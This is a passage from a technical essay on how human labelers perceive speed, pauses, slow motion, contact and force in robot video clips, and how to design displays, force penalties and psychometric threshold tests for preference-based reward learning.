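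After three handovers with each model, participants answered ten questions about safety, trust, naturalness and similar qualities. None of the ratings differed significantly between the models, and neither did the time people took to reach for the object. Many participants said they couldn't see any difference. A couple noticed that the hand moved in two different planes, but not that the two models differed within each plane.

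People may still be able to perceive differences in smoothness despite this result. All four models were smooth, and the robot's joint limits made every reach take 4 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a handover between people. For a straight reach of distance D that takes time T, the smallest possible S is 720 × D²/T⁵. Stretching a reach from 1.2 to 4 seconds reduces this minimum by a factor of about 400, which leaves very little jerk to notice. Safety ratings were also between 6.4 and 6.6 out of 7, leaving little room for one model to score higher. Participants rated each model from memory, without seeing two movements side by side.

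Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, asked 21 people to watch a simulated robot write 52 letters, using movements learned from human handwriting. They rated the writing from 0 (the original font) to 100 (human writing), and the average score was 71.5. They then rated how much each feature had influenced them, from 1 to 5. Speed scored lowest at 2.81, compared with 3.71 for position, 3.57 for stroke order and 3.52 for force. The simulator showed force through the thickness and transparency of the line.

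People had to judge both the movement and the finished letter. The letter stays on the screen after the robot stops, but the robot's speed is visible only while it moves, which may be why speed seemed less important. People also reported for themselves what influenced them, and the experiment had no version with altered timing to check those reports against. It also had no conventionally programmed movement for comparison, so the 71.5 doesn't show how much the human timing helped.

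Pauses can be useful, so labelers need to see the reason for them. Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment by Admoni and others in which a robot slowed its handovers until the person looked back at it. This made people more aware of where the robot was looking. Pan and colleagues reported that small delays in a robot character's reactions improved people's impressions of fast handovers. In both experiments, the people giving their impressions were taking part in the handovers. Someone watching a clip that shows only the robot's hand could easily mistake a helpful pause for hesitation.

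### Is it speed or position?

Suppose two robots walk at 1.00 and 1.04 m/s. By the thresholds above, even practiced observers would often get the comparison wrong if they could judge only by speed. But if the robots start at the same position, after 1.5 seconds one has covered 150 cm and the other 156 cm. With a fixed camera that shows 2.5 meters across 1,000 pixels, the faster robot finishes 24 pixels ahead. Labelers can then answer correctly by looking at the last frame, without perceiving any difference in speed.

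Position works as a substitute for speed only when the robots start from the same place. If the faster robot starts 10 cm behind and gains 6 cm, it ends 4 cm behind, and labelers who judge by position pick the slower one. Clips cut at random from longer trajectories will often have this problem. A robot can also gain a few centimeters by leaning forward. If the camera keeps each robot centered, the position cue mostly disappears, and accuracy may fall even though the walking is the same.

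Longer clips strengthen the cue because the gap grows to 16 cm after 4 seconds and 32 cm after 8 seconds, while the difference in speed stays at 4%. If labelers are more accurate on longer clips, they may therefore be seeing more easily which machine is ahead, rather than perceiving speed better.

Laboratories have the same problem, because observers asked to judge speed can use distance or duration instead. In the experiment with approaching lines, Lee and colleagues made both displays cover the same distance in the same time. One moved at a constant speed, while the other was slower in the first half and faster in the second.

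A designer can run a simpler check by showing some labelers the two robots starting level, and showing others the same movements with the faster robot starting 10 cm behind. If the first group prefers the faster robot and the second prefers the slower one, they are judging position. This is harmless if the goal is to get as far as possible from a common start, but if the goal is to walk quickly, the designer should line up the starting points or measure the speed.

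### Pauses that fall between frames

At 20 frames per second, a new picture appears every 50 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond pause therefore lasts one frame, and how it looks depends on when it starts. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, the distances between successive pictures would be:

| What happens | Movement between pictures (cm) |
|---|---|
| The robot keeps moving | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| It pauses exactly when a frame is taken | 5, 0, 5, 5 |
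| It pauses halfway between two frames | 5, 2.5, 2.5, 5 |
| It keeps moving, but the video repeats a frame | 5, 0, 10, 5 |

In the third row, the robot never appears to stop. In the last row, a fault in the video looks like a pause followed by a jump. Labelers may blame the robot for this, so the designer should check the clips for repeated frames. At 60 frames per second, a 50-millisecond pause always produces at least two successive steps between frames without movement. The clip therefore contains the pause, but whether people notice it still needs testing.

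A low frame rate can also disguise vibration. If a gripper shakes 20 times a second, a camera taking 20 sharp pictures a second records it at the same point in its motion each time, and the gripper looks still. If it shakes 18 times a second, it appears to sway slowly, twice a second. People are good at noticing changes at that rate, so labelers might reject the robot for a slow sway it doesn't have.

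Choppy video is more noticeable when things move fast. *Smooth Movers* (McDonnell, Newell and O'Sullivan, 2007) tested how often software has to update an animated person's pose for the movement to look smooth. Slower or less intense movements generally needed fewer updates. The update rate needed also depended on the complexity of the movement and the number of figures, but not on the type of character, its clothing or the complexity of the scene.

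A low frame rate can bias comparisons between robots that move at different speeds, even if both clips have the same frame rate. At 20 frames per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s jumps 10 cm between frames, and one moving at 0.5 m/s jumps 2.5 cm. Labelers may then prefer the slower robot because its video looks smoother. Recording at 60 frames per second reduces the jumps to 3.3 and 0.8 cm.

### Slow motion

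Playing a clip at quarter speed stretches a 50-millisecond pause to 200 milliseconds and turns a tremor of 8 cycles per second into one of 2 per second. Both should be easier to see. But the camera has to record at a high enough frame rate, because a video recorded at 20 frames per second shows only five new frames per second at quarter speed. A 1.5-second clip also takes 6 seconds to watch.

Slow motion doesn't help people compare steady speeds. At half speed, 1.00 and 1.04 m/s become 0.50 and 0.52 m/s on the screen, which still differ by 4%. Slow motion could make the comparison harder, because people are worse at telling low speeds apart.

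Slow-motion playback also makes rough movements look gentler. Playing a clip at half speed divides the on-screen speed by two, acceleration by four and jerk by eight. A stop sudden enough to rattle the cups may then look careful.

Viewers can correct for the playback speed only if they know it. The true duration of an action is

true duration = duration of the clip × playback speed

A reach that took 2 seconds lasts 4 seconds at half speed. If labelers think the clip is running at 70% of normal speed, they will conclude that the reach took 2.8 seconds. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, review experiments in which people made this kind of error. The error grew as the video got slower, and it disappeared when people were told the playback speed.

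#### Does slow motion make actions look deliberate?

Slow motion can also change what people think of the person in the video. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, showed 1,610 people surveillance footage of a murder or a clip of violent contact in professional football. Viewers were more likely to see the action as intentional in slow motion, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 people, quoted by Bownds (2016) in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, showing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

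The evidence from sports officials is mixed. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees who watched tackles in slow motion tended to choose more severe punishments. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* reports that playback speed had no significant effect on elite officials' judgments of intent. Those officials have long practice in making specific judgments, which labelers usually lack, so labelers may react more like ordinary viewers.

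All this research is about people's actions, but a robot that knocks over a cup would plausibly also look more careless in slow motion, because it would seem to have had time to stop. Slowing both clips equally wouldn't solve this, since only the clip with the knock would look worse. A designer can test for the effect by showing the same pairs to one group of labelers at normal speed and to another in slow motion, then comparing how often each group rejects the clip with the knock.

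Long sessions may also distort judgments, because people get used to a playback speed. *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, a comment on the intent experiments, describes work in which people did so after 30 seconds of viewing, with further 5-second exposures to maintain the effect. It recommends short viewing times and no repeated slow-motion viewing. Labelers could watch each pair at normal speed first, then see a slow replay of only the moment in question, with the playback speed shown on the screen.

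### Synchronized clips, path traces and speed plots

Playing the two clips in sync makes small differences in timing easier to see. If one robot shelves a cup in 10 seconds and the other in 10.4, the second is visibly still moving when the first has finished. But labelers may then treat the comparison as a race and favor the robot that finishes first, even if it sets the cup down less carefully.

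The designer also has to choose which moments to line up. Suppose one robot waits 0.6 seconds before reaching for the cup. Labelers can see the wait if both clips start at the command, but not if both start when the arm first moves. Lining up the moment of the grasp makes the two grasps easy to compare but hides which robot got there sooner. Some software stretches parts of one clip until both robots reach every stage together, which removes all differences in pace. This helps labelers compare the shapes of the two movements, but their answers should not be used to teach a robot how fast to move.

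A path trace draws a line behind the robot's hand. It shows detours and overshoots, so labelers don't have to remember them, but a plain line looks the same whether the hand moved quickly, slowly or with a long pause. Adding a dot every 0.1 seconds shows the timing. The dots are 10 cm apart at 1.00 m/s and 10.4 cm apart at 1.04 m/s, and they bunch up where the hand slows down. Because the trace stays on the screen, labelers may give a harmless 2 mm wobble more weight than they would in an ordinary clip.

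Plotting speed against time shows acceleration and pauses directly, but the plot can mislead. If position readings are off by up to 1 mm and arrive 100 times a second, the calculated speed can be off by 0.2 m/s. Averaging over 200 milliseconds smooths out most of this noise, but it also turns a complete stop of 50 milliseconds into a dip of 25%. The plot's scale also affects how large a difference looks. The gap between 1.00 and 1.04 m/s takes up 3% of the height if the axis runs from 0 to 1.2 m/s, and half the height if it runs from 0.98 to 1.06. Both clips need the same scale, and it should start at zero unless small differences matter for the task.

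Any display that makes a difference easier to see can also increase the weight that difference gets in the reward model. Suppose labelers mildly prefer faster robots and, from ordinary clips, pick a robot moving at 1.04 m/s over one moving at 1 m/s 58% of the time. With a speed plot, they can always tell which is faster, and they might pick it 95% of the time if the clips are otherwise the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in return rises about ninefold, from 0.32 to 2.9, although the labelers care no more about speed than before. The comparisons need to include pairs in which the faster robot does something worse, such as spilling a cup, so that a 4% gain in speed doesn't outweigh the spill in the learned reward.

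## Showing contact and force

Slow motion and speed plots help labelers compare movements, but a robot can also do damage without moving much. A gripper that holds a cup gently may look the same as one that squeezes it hard. People interviewed about FARPLS, a system for comparing robot clips, said they couldn't observe contact force.

A force is visible only through what it moves or bends. When a robot presses on a surface,

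compression = force / stiffness

where stiffness is the force needed per meter of compression. With 2 pixels per millimeter and some illustrative materials:

| Surface | Stiffness | Pressed with 5 N | Pressed with 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard plastic | 100,000 N/m | 0.05 mm, 0.1 pixel | 0.5 mm, 1 pixel |
| Firm rubber | 10,000 N/m | 0.5 mm, 1 pixel | 5 mm, 10 pixels |
| Sponge | 1,000 N/m | 5 mm, 10 pixels | Squashed flat |

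Pressing on hard plastic with 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kg, changes the picture by only a pixel. Zooming in to 20 pixels per millimeter would increase the change to 10 pixels, but a picture 1,000 pixels wide would then cover only 5 cm.

In *DexForce*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) taught a robot hand by moving its fingers, but the recorded fingertip position stayed the same however hard the person pressed a finger against a surface. To make the robot press by itself, the researchers had to command a position inside the surface, 4.5 mm deeper for each newton. The finger can't reach that position, so it pushes against the surface. The force therefore shows up in the robot's commands, even though a clip doesn't show it.

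Impacts are hard to see because they are short. Suppose a 1 kg gripper moving at 0.5 m/s hits a shelf and stops. The average force is 25 N if it stops in 20 milliseconds and 250 N if it stops in 2 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, the frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so even the longer impact falls entirely between two frames 60% of the time. When that happens, the clip shows the gripper moving in one frame and stationary in the next, whatever the force was. At 60 frames per second, at least one frame always catches the 20-millisecond impact, but it shows only that the gripper touched the shelf.

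### Judging weight from a lift

People can infer some forces from movement. *Aging deteriorates the ability to discriminate the weight of an object* (Albergoni, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 young and 20 older adults, who watched pairs of clips of someone moving a box from chest height to a shelf overhead and said which box was heavier. One box in each pair weighed 7.5 kg. The discrimination threshold was 1.67 kg (about 16 N, or 22% of that weight) for the typical young viewer and 3.31 kg (about 32 N, or 44%) for the typical older one. Even when the other box weighed 15 kg, the typical older viewer picked it only 83% of the time. Viewers with a stronger grip did better, even after the researchers adjusted for age.

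The weight of small objects may be harder to judge. *Does that look heavy to you?* (2013) used clips of small boxes (50 to 900 g) and large ones (3 to 18 kg). According to Albergoni and colleagues, older viewers did worse than younger ones with the small boxes but not with the large ones, perhaps because lifting a large box involves the whole body.

The timing of a lift probably gives more clues to weight than its path does. In *Development of visual perception of others' actions* (2019), an actor lifted identical-looking bottles of different weights, and neither the height nor the width of her movement varied significantly with the weight. A plain path trace would leave out any clues in the timing.

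A robot arm may not give these clues, because its controller tries to follow the same path at the same speed whatever the load. If the arm sags 1 mm for every 20 N of load, an extra kilogram lowers the hand by half a millimeter, or 1 pixel. *Understanding Object Weight from Human and Humanoid Lifting Actions* (Sciutti, Patane and colleagues, 2014) found that people judged weight about as well from a humanoid robot's lifts as from a person's, without any training. But the researchers had first identified the features of a lift that people rely on and built them into the robot's movements. In *Passer Kinematic Cues for Object Weight Prediction in a Simulated Robot-Human Handover* (Günter, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024), people in virtual reality also used a simulated agent's movement to predict an object's weight, and adjusted their grasp before taking it.

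Some people are consistently better than others at judging weight. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues gave 71 people five tasks. In one, people compared two lifts, and in another they watched two bowling balls collide and chose the heavier. People who did well on half of a task's trials tended to do well on the other half, so a designer who needs labelers to judge weight could select them with a short test. The test should resemble the real task, because skill at comparing lifts was only weakly related to skill at comparing bowling balls. The researchers attribute this weak relation partly to a known bias in judging mass from collisions, which is stronger in some people than in others.

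### Judging collisions

*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) tested how much a collision can be distorted before it looks wrong to viewers. Groups of 14 or 15 people watched a moving ball hit a stationary object and said whether the event looked natural or distorted. The software adjusted the distortion after each answer until it found the size that the person accepted as natural half the time.

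When the struck ball started moving too late, people accepted an average delay of about 60 milliseconds. The researchers assumed that acceptance follows a bell-shaped curve, which gives

share of delays accepted = 0.5^((delay / 60 ms)²)

People would accept a delay of 20 milliseconds 93% of the time, 50 milliseconds 62% of the time and 100 milliseconds 15% of the time. If a simulator registers a contact one frame late at 20 frames per second, which is a 50-millisecond delay, most labelers probably won't object.

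Viewers accepted balls that left the collision too fast more readily than balls that left too slowly. They also tolerated much larger errors in the striking ball's path than in the struck ball's. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people were watching the struck ball. Labelers who watch a cup may likewise miss how the gripper recoils from it.

People found it hardest to judge how fast an object should spin after being hit off-center. A spin that is wrong for one object would be right for another of the same shape but a different density, and viewers can't see density. Robot clips have the same problem. Suppose a gripper gives two cups the same brief knock of 0.1 newton-seconds, and the friction coefficient between cup and table is 0.4. The full cup, which weighs 300 g, slides 14 mm, and the empty one, which weighs 150 g, slides 57 mm. Labelers who don't know which cup is full would probably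 think the empty one was hit harder.

Viewers can also miss bad physics when the result is impressive. In *Collisions and Perception* (2001), O'Sullivan and Dingliana simulated collisions between L-shaped objects at several levels of accuracy. At the lowest level, the software treated the objects as spheres, which left out most of the spin, so they added a random spin. People rated these collisions about as believable as the accurate ones, and almost all of them said the collisions with a lot of spin were the most realistic.

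In another of their experiments, 20 people rated collisions as less believable when the software paused the balls for 100 or 300 milliseconds on contact. Almost everyone complained that the balls seemed to stick together or were less bouncy, mistaking the delay for a property of the material. A repeated video frame at impact could similarly make a hard knock look soft.

In *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism*, Meding, Bruijns and colleagues (2020) asked nine people to rate, from 1 to 9, how likely it was that one ball had caused another to move. Ratings fell as the delay at contact grew from 0 to 400 milliseconds. Realistic-looking billiard balls scored lowest when they moved in a simplified way, with the first ball stopping dead, and highest when they rebounded and slid as real balls do. With realistic motion, a collision with a 100-millisecond delay looked as causal as one with simplified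 motion and no delay. Showing the balls in 3D made no difference. A designer who has to choose should therefore simulate the contact correctly before improving the textures.

### What slipping and breaking reveal

A labeler can sometimes work out a force from its consequences. Suppose two fingers hold a cup weighing 3 N, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction at each finger can support a weight of up to half the pressing force, so each finger must press with at least 3 N. The cup slips if the grip is weaker than that, but if it stays put, the grip could have been 3 N or 30 N, and the labeler can tell that it was too strong only if the cup is damaged.

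How precisely a successful grasp shows the grip force depends on the object. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (Kang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives force ranges for several foods. A potato chip needed between 0.9 and 1.8 N, so a chip that neither slips nor cracks shows the force to within a factor of two. A cherry tomato could take anything from 0.5 to 7 N. A steel mug would set almost no upper limit on the force.

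Appearance alone isn't enough to judge contact or force. A cherry tomato that had softened for two days looked almost the same as before, but the gripper had to close to a different width to hold it. The image also changed very little when the gripper made contact.

In *Feel the Force*, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that a gripper can succeed at a task while using too much force. They tested one that could only open or close fully. It failed in all 15 attempts to pick up soft bread and all 15 with an egg because it crushed them. With a rigid bottle cap, it succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts, though it often used too much force and once broke its own pads. A clip of a successful attempt would show the cap coming off but not the excessive force.

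Slipping is visible if it is large enough. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* looked for the smallest foot slip that viewers notice, and found that simple camera motion may hide larger slips. If a fixed camera shows 2.5 meters across 1,000 pixels, a 1 cm slip covers 4 pixels.

The experiments suggest that people can judge forces that bend soft materials, change how a body moves or leave obvious damage. They can't reliably judge a light touch or the force between two stiff objects. They tend to answer that there was no contact even when they can see the bodies, as in Stüvel and colleagues' animations of people colliding.

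### Ratings of surgical video

Surgery is a closer parallel to labeling, because people routinely rate videos of surgeons operating through a robot. GEARS, a common scoring system, includes "force control" among its six categories. An expert surgeon scored force control by eye for *Preliminary translational assessment of robotic surgery skills for vascular dissection* (2026). Tissue is soft, so a rater can see some stretching and dragging.

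Measured force varies with surgical skill. *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery* (2023) reports that force readings distinguished novices, intermediates and experts on a surgical robot. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (2021), a review, concludes that experts generally use less force.

Video ratings did less well in *Evaluating the evaluators* (2025), where crowdsourced raters used GEARS to score two kinds of operation. Scores for novices and experts didn't differ significantly in either, and the scores covered a very narrow range. This is weak evidence about force, because the comparison used the total score, and force control is only one part of it. The force readings and the crowd ratings also came from different tasks and surgeons. A direct test would compare raters' force scores with sensor readings from the same operations.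 A designer can do this with robot clips by asking labelers which of two robots pressed harder and checking their answers against a sensor.

### Robots that work with and without force readings

Recent robotics experiments show how much information about contact a camera misses. But they test the programs that control robots, not human labelers, so they can't show how well people would judge the same videos.

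In *DexForce*, controllers that learned to reproduce the measured forces succeeded in 76% of attempts across six tasks, while controllers that learned only finger positions almost always failed. A controller that received both images and force readings while it worked opened an earphone case in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 1 in 30 for one that received images alone. A signal showing only whether each finger was touching something worked less well than full force readings on all six tasks, and usually no better than images alone. When a box was made 100 g heavier without changing how it looked, success at flipping it fell to about half, though controllers with force readings still did better than those without.

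Fan and Guo (2026), in *PredTac*, point out that when a robot plugs in a USB connector, the same view from its wrist camera can mean that the connector is touching nothing, is caught on an edge or is partly inserted. They trained a program to predict what touch sensors would report, using three successive camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings. Each type of controller then made 30 attempts at each of three tasks:

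| Controller's information | USB insertion | Pulling out a barbed part | Turning a valve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and robot readings | 3% | 23% | 37% | 21% |
| The same, plus predicted touch | 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The same, plus measured touch | 77% | 53% | 87% | 72% |

Predicted touch worked well, so the images and robot readings together must have held useful information about contact that the first controller didn't learn to use. A person watching a clip doesn't have the robot readings and hasn't practiced on thousands of images paired with touch data. Predicting touch helped less in simulation, raising success by 8 to 14 percentage points.

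A camera can measure force well if part of the robot is soft. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, filmed a flexible gripper whose fingers bend visibly under load. After training on 47.5 minutes of paired video and force readings, their program estimated the force with an average error of 0.91 N. An estimate based on the gripper's motor current was off by 4.20 N. That error of 0.91 N is small enough for many purposes, but not for handling potato chips, whose safe range is 0.9 N wide.

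Soft fingers might help labelers too. If a fingertip has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, increasing the force from 2 to 5 N bends it another 3 mm, or 6 pixels. Stripes on the finger would make the bending easier to see. But soft fingers also change how the robot handles objects, so this works only if the finished robot will have them.

### Putting force on the screen

If the robot has a force sensor, the designer can draw a force trace under each clip, with a marker that moves as the clip plays, or color the gripper according to its force. Color lets the labeler keep watching the action, while a trace shows the whole history at once.

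A display that shows only the force at the instant of each frame can miss short impacts, just as the picture can. At 20 frames per second, it would miss 60% of knocks lasting 20 milliseconds. Averaging the force over each frame is also misleading, because a 50 N knock lasting 20 milliseconds would appear as 20 N. It's better to show the highest force since the previous frame and keep it on screen for about half a second, but labelers then need to know that the knock itself was much shorter.

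The range of the color scale also matters. On a scale from 0 to 50 N, forces of 0.9 and 1.8 N have nearly the same color, although 0.9 N barely holds a potato chip and 1.8 N nearly breaks it. To find out how much people care about force, a neutral scale makes more sense than one that shows safe forces in green and higher forces in red. Labelers who always reject red are only repeating the designer's limit, which the designer could have put into the reward without asking them. As with speed plots, the comparisons should include pairs in which the gentler robot does something else worse, and the reward model needs the force readings as input.

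Some evidence suggests that people work better with force information. Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 29 novice surgeons to operate a robot with or without controls that let them feel the force at the instrument tips (*Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*). Those with force feedback sutured better. But they felt the force while acting on it, which is easier than reading it from a graph while watching two videos.

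#### Sound

A microphone takes tens of thousands of samples per second, so it records impacts that fall between video frames. Labelers can also listen without looking away from the video. But a robot that presses steadily makes no noise, and loudness depends on the material as well as the force, so a light tap on a metal tray can be louder than a hard push into foam.

Meding and colleagues describe earlier work in which a sound at the moment of collision made people more likely to perceive one object as causing the other to move, and more tolerant of delays. Adding a click to every contact could therefore make a faulty collision look convincing. In a simulator, the designer should generate the sound from the calculated impact, with harder impacts sounding louder. Clips with sound should play one after the other, because labelers can't tell which of two simultaneous clips a knock came from.

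### Putting force into the reward

A designer with a force sensor can also add a force penalty to the reward, like the torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues left out. The designer then has to choose which feature of the force to penalize. Suppose robot A presses on a shelf with a steady 5 N for 2 seconds. Robot B presses with 1 N for the same time, except for one 20-millisecond knock of 50 N.

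| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average force | 5 N | 1.5 N |
| Highest force | 5 N | 50 N |
| Force above 10 N, multiplied by its duration | 0 | 0.8 newton-seconds |

A penalty on average force favors robot B, and the other two penalties favor robot A. If knocks cause the damage, the average is the wrong choice. Average and peak force can differ widely in surgery. In *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy is superior to laparoscopic cholecystectomy in the initial training* (2021), novices using a robot applied 1.8 N on average while in contact, but their highest force averaged 10.7 N. *Feasibility of intraoperative force quantification during robotic paraesophageal hernia repair* (2026) studied nine operations and also found brief periods of high force rather than a sustained load.

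Penalizing all force also lets the agent avoid the penalty by not touching anything. While the gripper is holding a potato chip, the penalty should apply to forces below 0.9 N as well as above 1.8 N.

Robots can also use a target force without any penalty. Chen, Wu and colleagues had their controller propose 32 actions at each step, each with a predicted force, and carry out the one whose force was closest to a target taken from human demonstrations. This raised success from 47% to 87% for lifting an empty can and from 0% to 73% for picking berries, in 15 attempts each, compared with carrying out a single proposal from the same controller. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a controller that set the gripper's force held objects stably in 59% of attempts, compared with 36% for a similar controller that set the position of the gripper's fingers. Neither improvement required people to compare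 clips, though people did have to demonstrate the tasks.

### When sensors mislead

Errors in force readings can affect both a display and a reward. Kang and colleagues measured several in their gripper, which sets its force through the power supplied to its motors. After the gripper had run for 20 minutes, the force had drifted by about 9%, and correcting for the motor's temperature brought this below 4%. The force also depended on whether the gripper was tightening or loosening. When they commanded 5 N while loosening, the fingers pressed with about 4 N. Calibrating the two directions separately reduced the average error to within 7%. If one robot in a comparison is cold and the other has warmed up, drift alone could make one look gentler.

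Most robots already record motor current, which can be used to estimate force without a force sensor. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' tests, the estimate was often substantial when the true force was near zero, so a trace based on it could show labelers a contact that never happened.

Every sensor also has a limited range. According to *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (2025), the da Vinci 5 surgical robot doesn't quantify forces above 6.5 N. A reward with that ceiling would penalize a 50 N knock no more than a 7 N one.

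Slow sampling also hides knocks. Adeniji and colleagues recorded human touch with a glove that took 200 readings per second, then combined the readings to match a camera running at 30 frames per second. If a designer combines readings by averaging them, a 20-millisecond knock of 50 N shrinks to 30 N. The designer should keep all the original readings, or at least the highest value in each interval.

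A sensor measures force only where it is mounted, and often only in some directions. Fingertip sensors don't register an elbow hitting the shelf, and the estimate from the bending gripper covers only the force pressing straight into the fingers. A wrist sensor also reports forces that don't come from contact. If the gripper weighs 1 kg and speeds up at 3 m/s², the sensor reads 3 N even when the gripper touches nothing. Subtracting the force expected from the movement corrects this. Without the correction, an agent that trains on the readings may learn to move slowly for no good reason. It may also learn to push with a part of the arm that has no sensor.

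### Checking a trained agent against the force log

Recording force shows whether training has made the robot rougher, even if force never appears in the clips or the reward. Suppose labelers prefer the trained arm to the original in 70% of comparisons, but the original exceeds 20 N in 4 of 200 attempts and the trained arm in 31. Training has probably rewarded something that goes along with hard contact, such as faster placement. The average force might hardly have changed, so the designer should compare the highest force in each attempt. If an arm never exceeds 20 N in 200 attempts, its true rate of doing so is probably below 1.5%.

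The log can also show whether labelers noticed force. The designer picks pairs in which the two robots finish equally well and equally fast, but one presses much harder. If labelers choose the gentler robot in 52 of 100 such pairs, they either couldn't see the difference or didn't care about it. The designer can find out which by adding a force trace to the same clips and showing them to other labelers. If the share rises to 85%, people care about force, and the original clips didn't show it well enough.

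The check should include objects that look the same but need different forces, such as full and empty cups or fresh and softened tomatoes. An agent that learned one grip from the clips will crush some or drop others. If a force sensor already contributes to the reward, the check should use a different sensor. For example, if the reward uses a sensor in the arm's wrist, the check could use a scale under the shelf, which would also register blows from the elbow.

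## Measuring the smallest difference people can tell, and choosing pairs by it

Published thresholds are only a rough guide to a designer's own clips. For speed alone, the thresholds above range from about 4% for practiced observers to about 40% for people who watched brief patches of dots. To find out which pairs people can judge, a designer can measure the threshold with the actual labelers and clips, which takes less than half an hour of labeling per property.

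### Making pairs with a known difference

The test needs calibration pairs, which differ by a known amount in one property. In a simulator, the designer can take one recorded reach, replay it from the same starting position at 102%, 105%, 110%, 120% and 140% of its original speed, and pair each version with the original. The faster arm should appear on the left in half of the pairs, in case labelers favor one side. A real arm doesn't always reach the commanded speed, so the designer has to use the logged speed instead.

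Labelers may judge speed by which arm is ahead, so the two test clips should start at the same point in the reach only if the clips in the real pairs do. Asking "Which arm moved faster?" tells labelers what to watch, so their accuracy on this question is a best case for ordinary labeling, where they are asked which clip is better.

With 60 answers at each of the five differences and 60 more on identical pairs, the test takes 360 answers, or 24 minutes at 4 seconds each. Each score is still rough. If people are right with probability p, the score from n answers has a standard error of

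√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For p = 75% and n = 60, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 11 points, so a score of 75% could come from a true rate between 64% and 86%. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take 288 answers at each difference. Fitting one curve to all the answers takes fewer, because the estimate at each difference then also uses the answers at neighboring differences.

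### Fitting the curve

*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the standard form of a psychometric function. For a choice between two clips, with the same error rate at both ends of the curve, it becomes

P(labeler says the right-hand arm is faster) = ℓ + (1 − 2ℓ) × F((x − α) / β)

Here x is how much faster the right-hand arm really is, in percent, and F(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three numbers describe the labelers:

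- α is their bias. If α is 2%, the right-hand arm has to be 2% faster before they choose it half the time.
- β is their imprecision. A larger β makes the curve flatter and the threshold larger.
- ℓ is their lapse rate, the share of obvious pairs that they get wrong.

Some invented scores show why the lapse rate is necessary:

| Difference in speed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61% |
| 5% | 75% |
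| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 40% | 95% |

Accuracy levels off at 95%, even though a difference of 40% is obvious to everyone. An unbiased curve with β = 4% and ℓ = 5% fits the scores and puts the 75% threshold at a difference of 5%. A curve without a lapse rate has to reach 100%, so errors on the obvious pairs flatten the fit and raise the estimated threshold to 8.5%. A designer who used that threshold would discard many pairs that labelers can judge.

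*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) used ordinary regression software, which leaves out the lapse rate, to fit a curve to each driver's comparisons of two accelerations. It defined the threshold as the distance between the curve's 50% and 75% points, so that a bias toward one answer wouldn't distort it. A designer can define the threshold the same way but should choose software that also fits the lapse rate, ℓ.

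The fitted lapse rate can be checked against the range of 0 to 6% that *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) assumes for a yes-or-no task. A value of 20% would suggest that labelers misunderstood the question. The measured rate can also replace the assumption by Christiano and colleagues that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ℓ = 5%.

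Labelers should do the test at their usual pace and pay. In the theory behind *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, paying more for correct answers makes people more sensitive and lowers their lapse rate, so a test that paid more than usual would overstate how well they do in ordinary sessions.

The steepness of the curve also differs between people. It varied sixfold from person to person in a set of perceptual comparisons that Xing analyzed. A curve fitted to everyone's answers together can hide a few labelers who can barely tell the clips apart, so it's worth fitting a separate curve for anyone who will give hundreds of labels.

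### Identical pairs

If labelers can answer "tie", pairs of identical clips show how often they report a difference that doesn't exist, because any answer other than "tie" or "can't tell" is a false report. If labelers must choose left or right, these pairs show only a bias toward one side.

The best example comes from robots that people watched in person. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (Rasch, Wachsmuth and König, 2018) compared a human-like arm movement with a conventional one, on both a humanoid robot and an industrial arm. Fifteen people saw both movements. A control group of ten saw the conventional movement repeated and did not know it was the same one. Everyone rated how different the movements were, from 1 (no difference) to 5 (a strong difference).

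| | Humanoid robot, before instructions | Humanoid robot, after instructions | Industrial arm, before instructions | Industrial arm, after instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different movements | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Same movement repeated | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Between the two ratings, the experimenters told people to watch for differences in the arm and joints. This could have led people to imagine differences, but the control group's ratings didn't rise. The increase from 1.6 to 4.0 therefore came from a real difference that most people had missed. One of the ten people in the control group still reported a difference and judged one movement more human-like.

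One in ten is a very uncertain estimate, because with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A designer needs a separate estimate for clips, because people watch many more of them and spend less time on each.

The false reports help estimate how many answers to real pairs are noise. Suppose labelers choose a side in 12 of 100 identical pairs and in 20 of 100 pairs that differ by 3% in speed. About 12 of those 20 choices are probably noise, split evenly between the two sides. Even if the other 8 are all correct, only about 14 of the 20 choices favor the faster arm.

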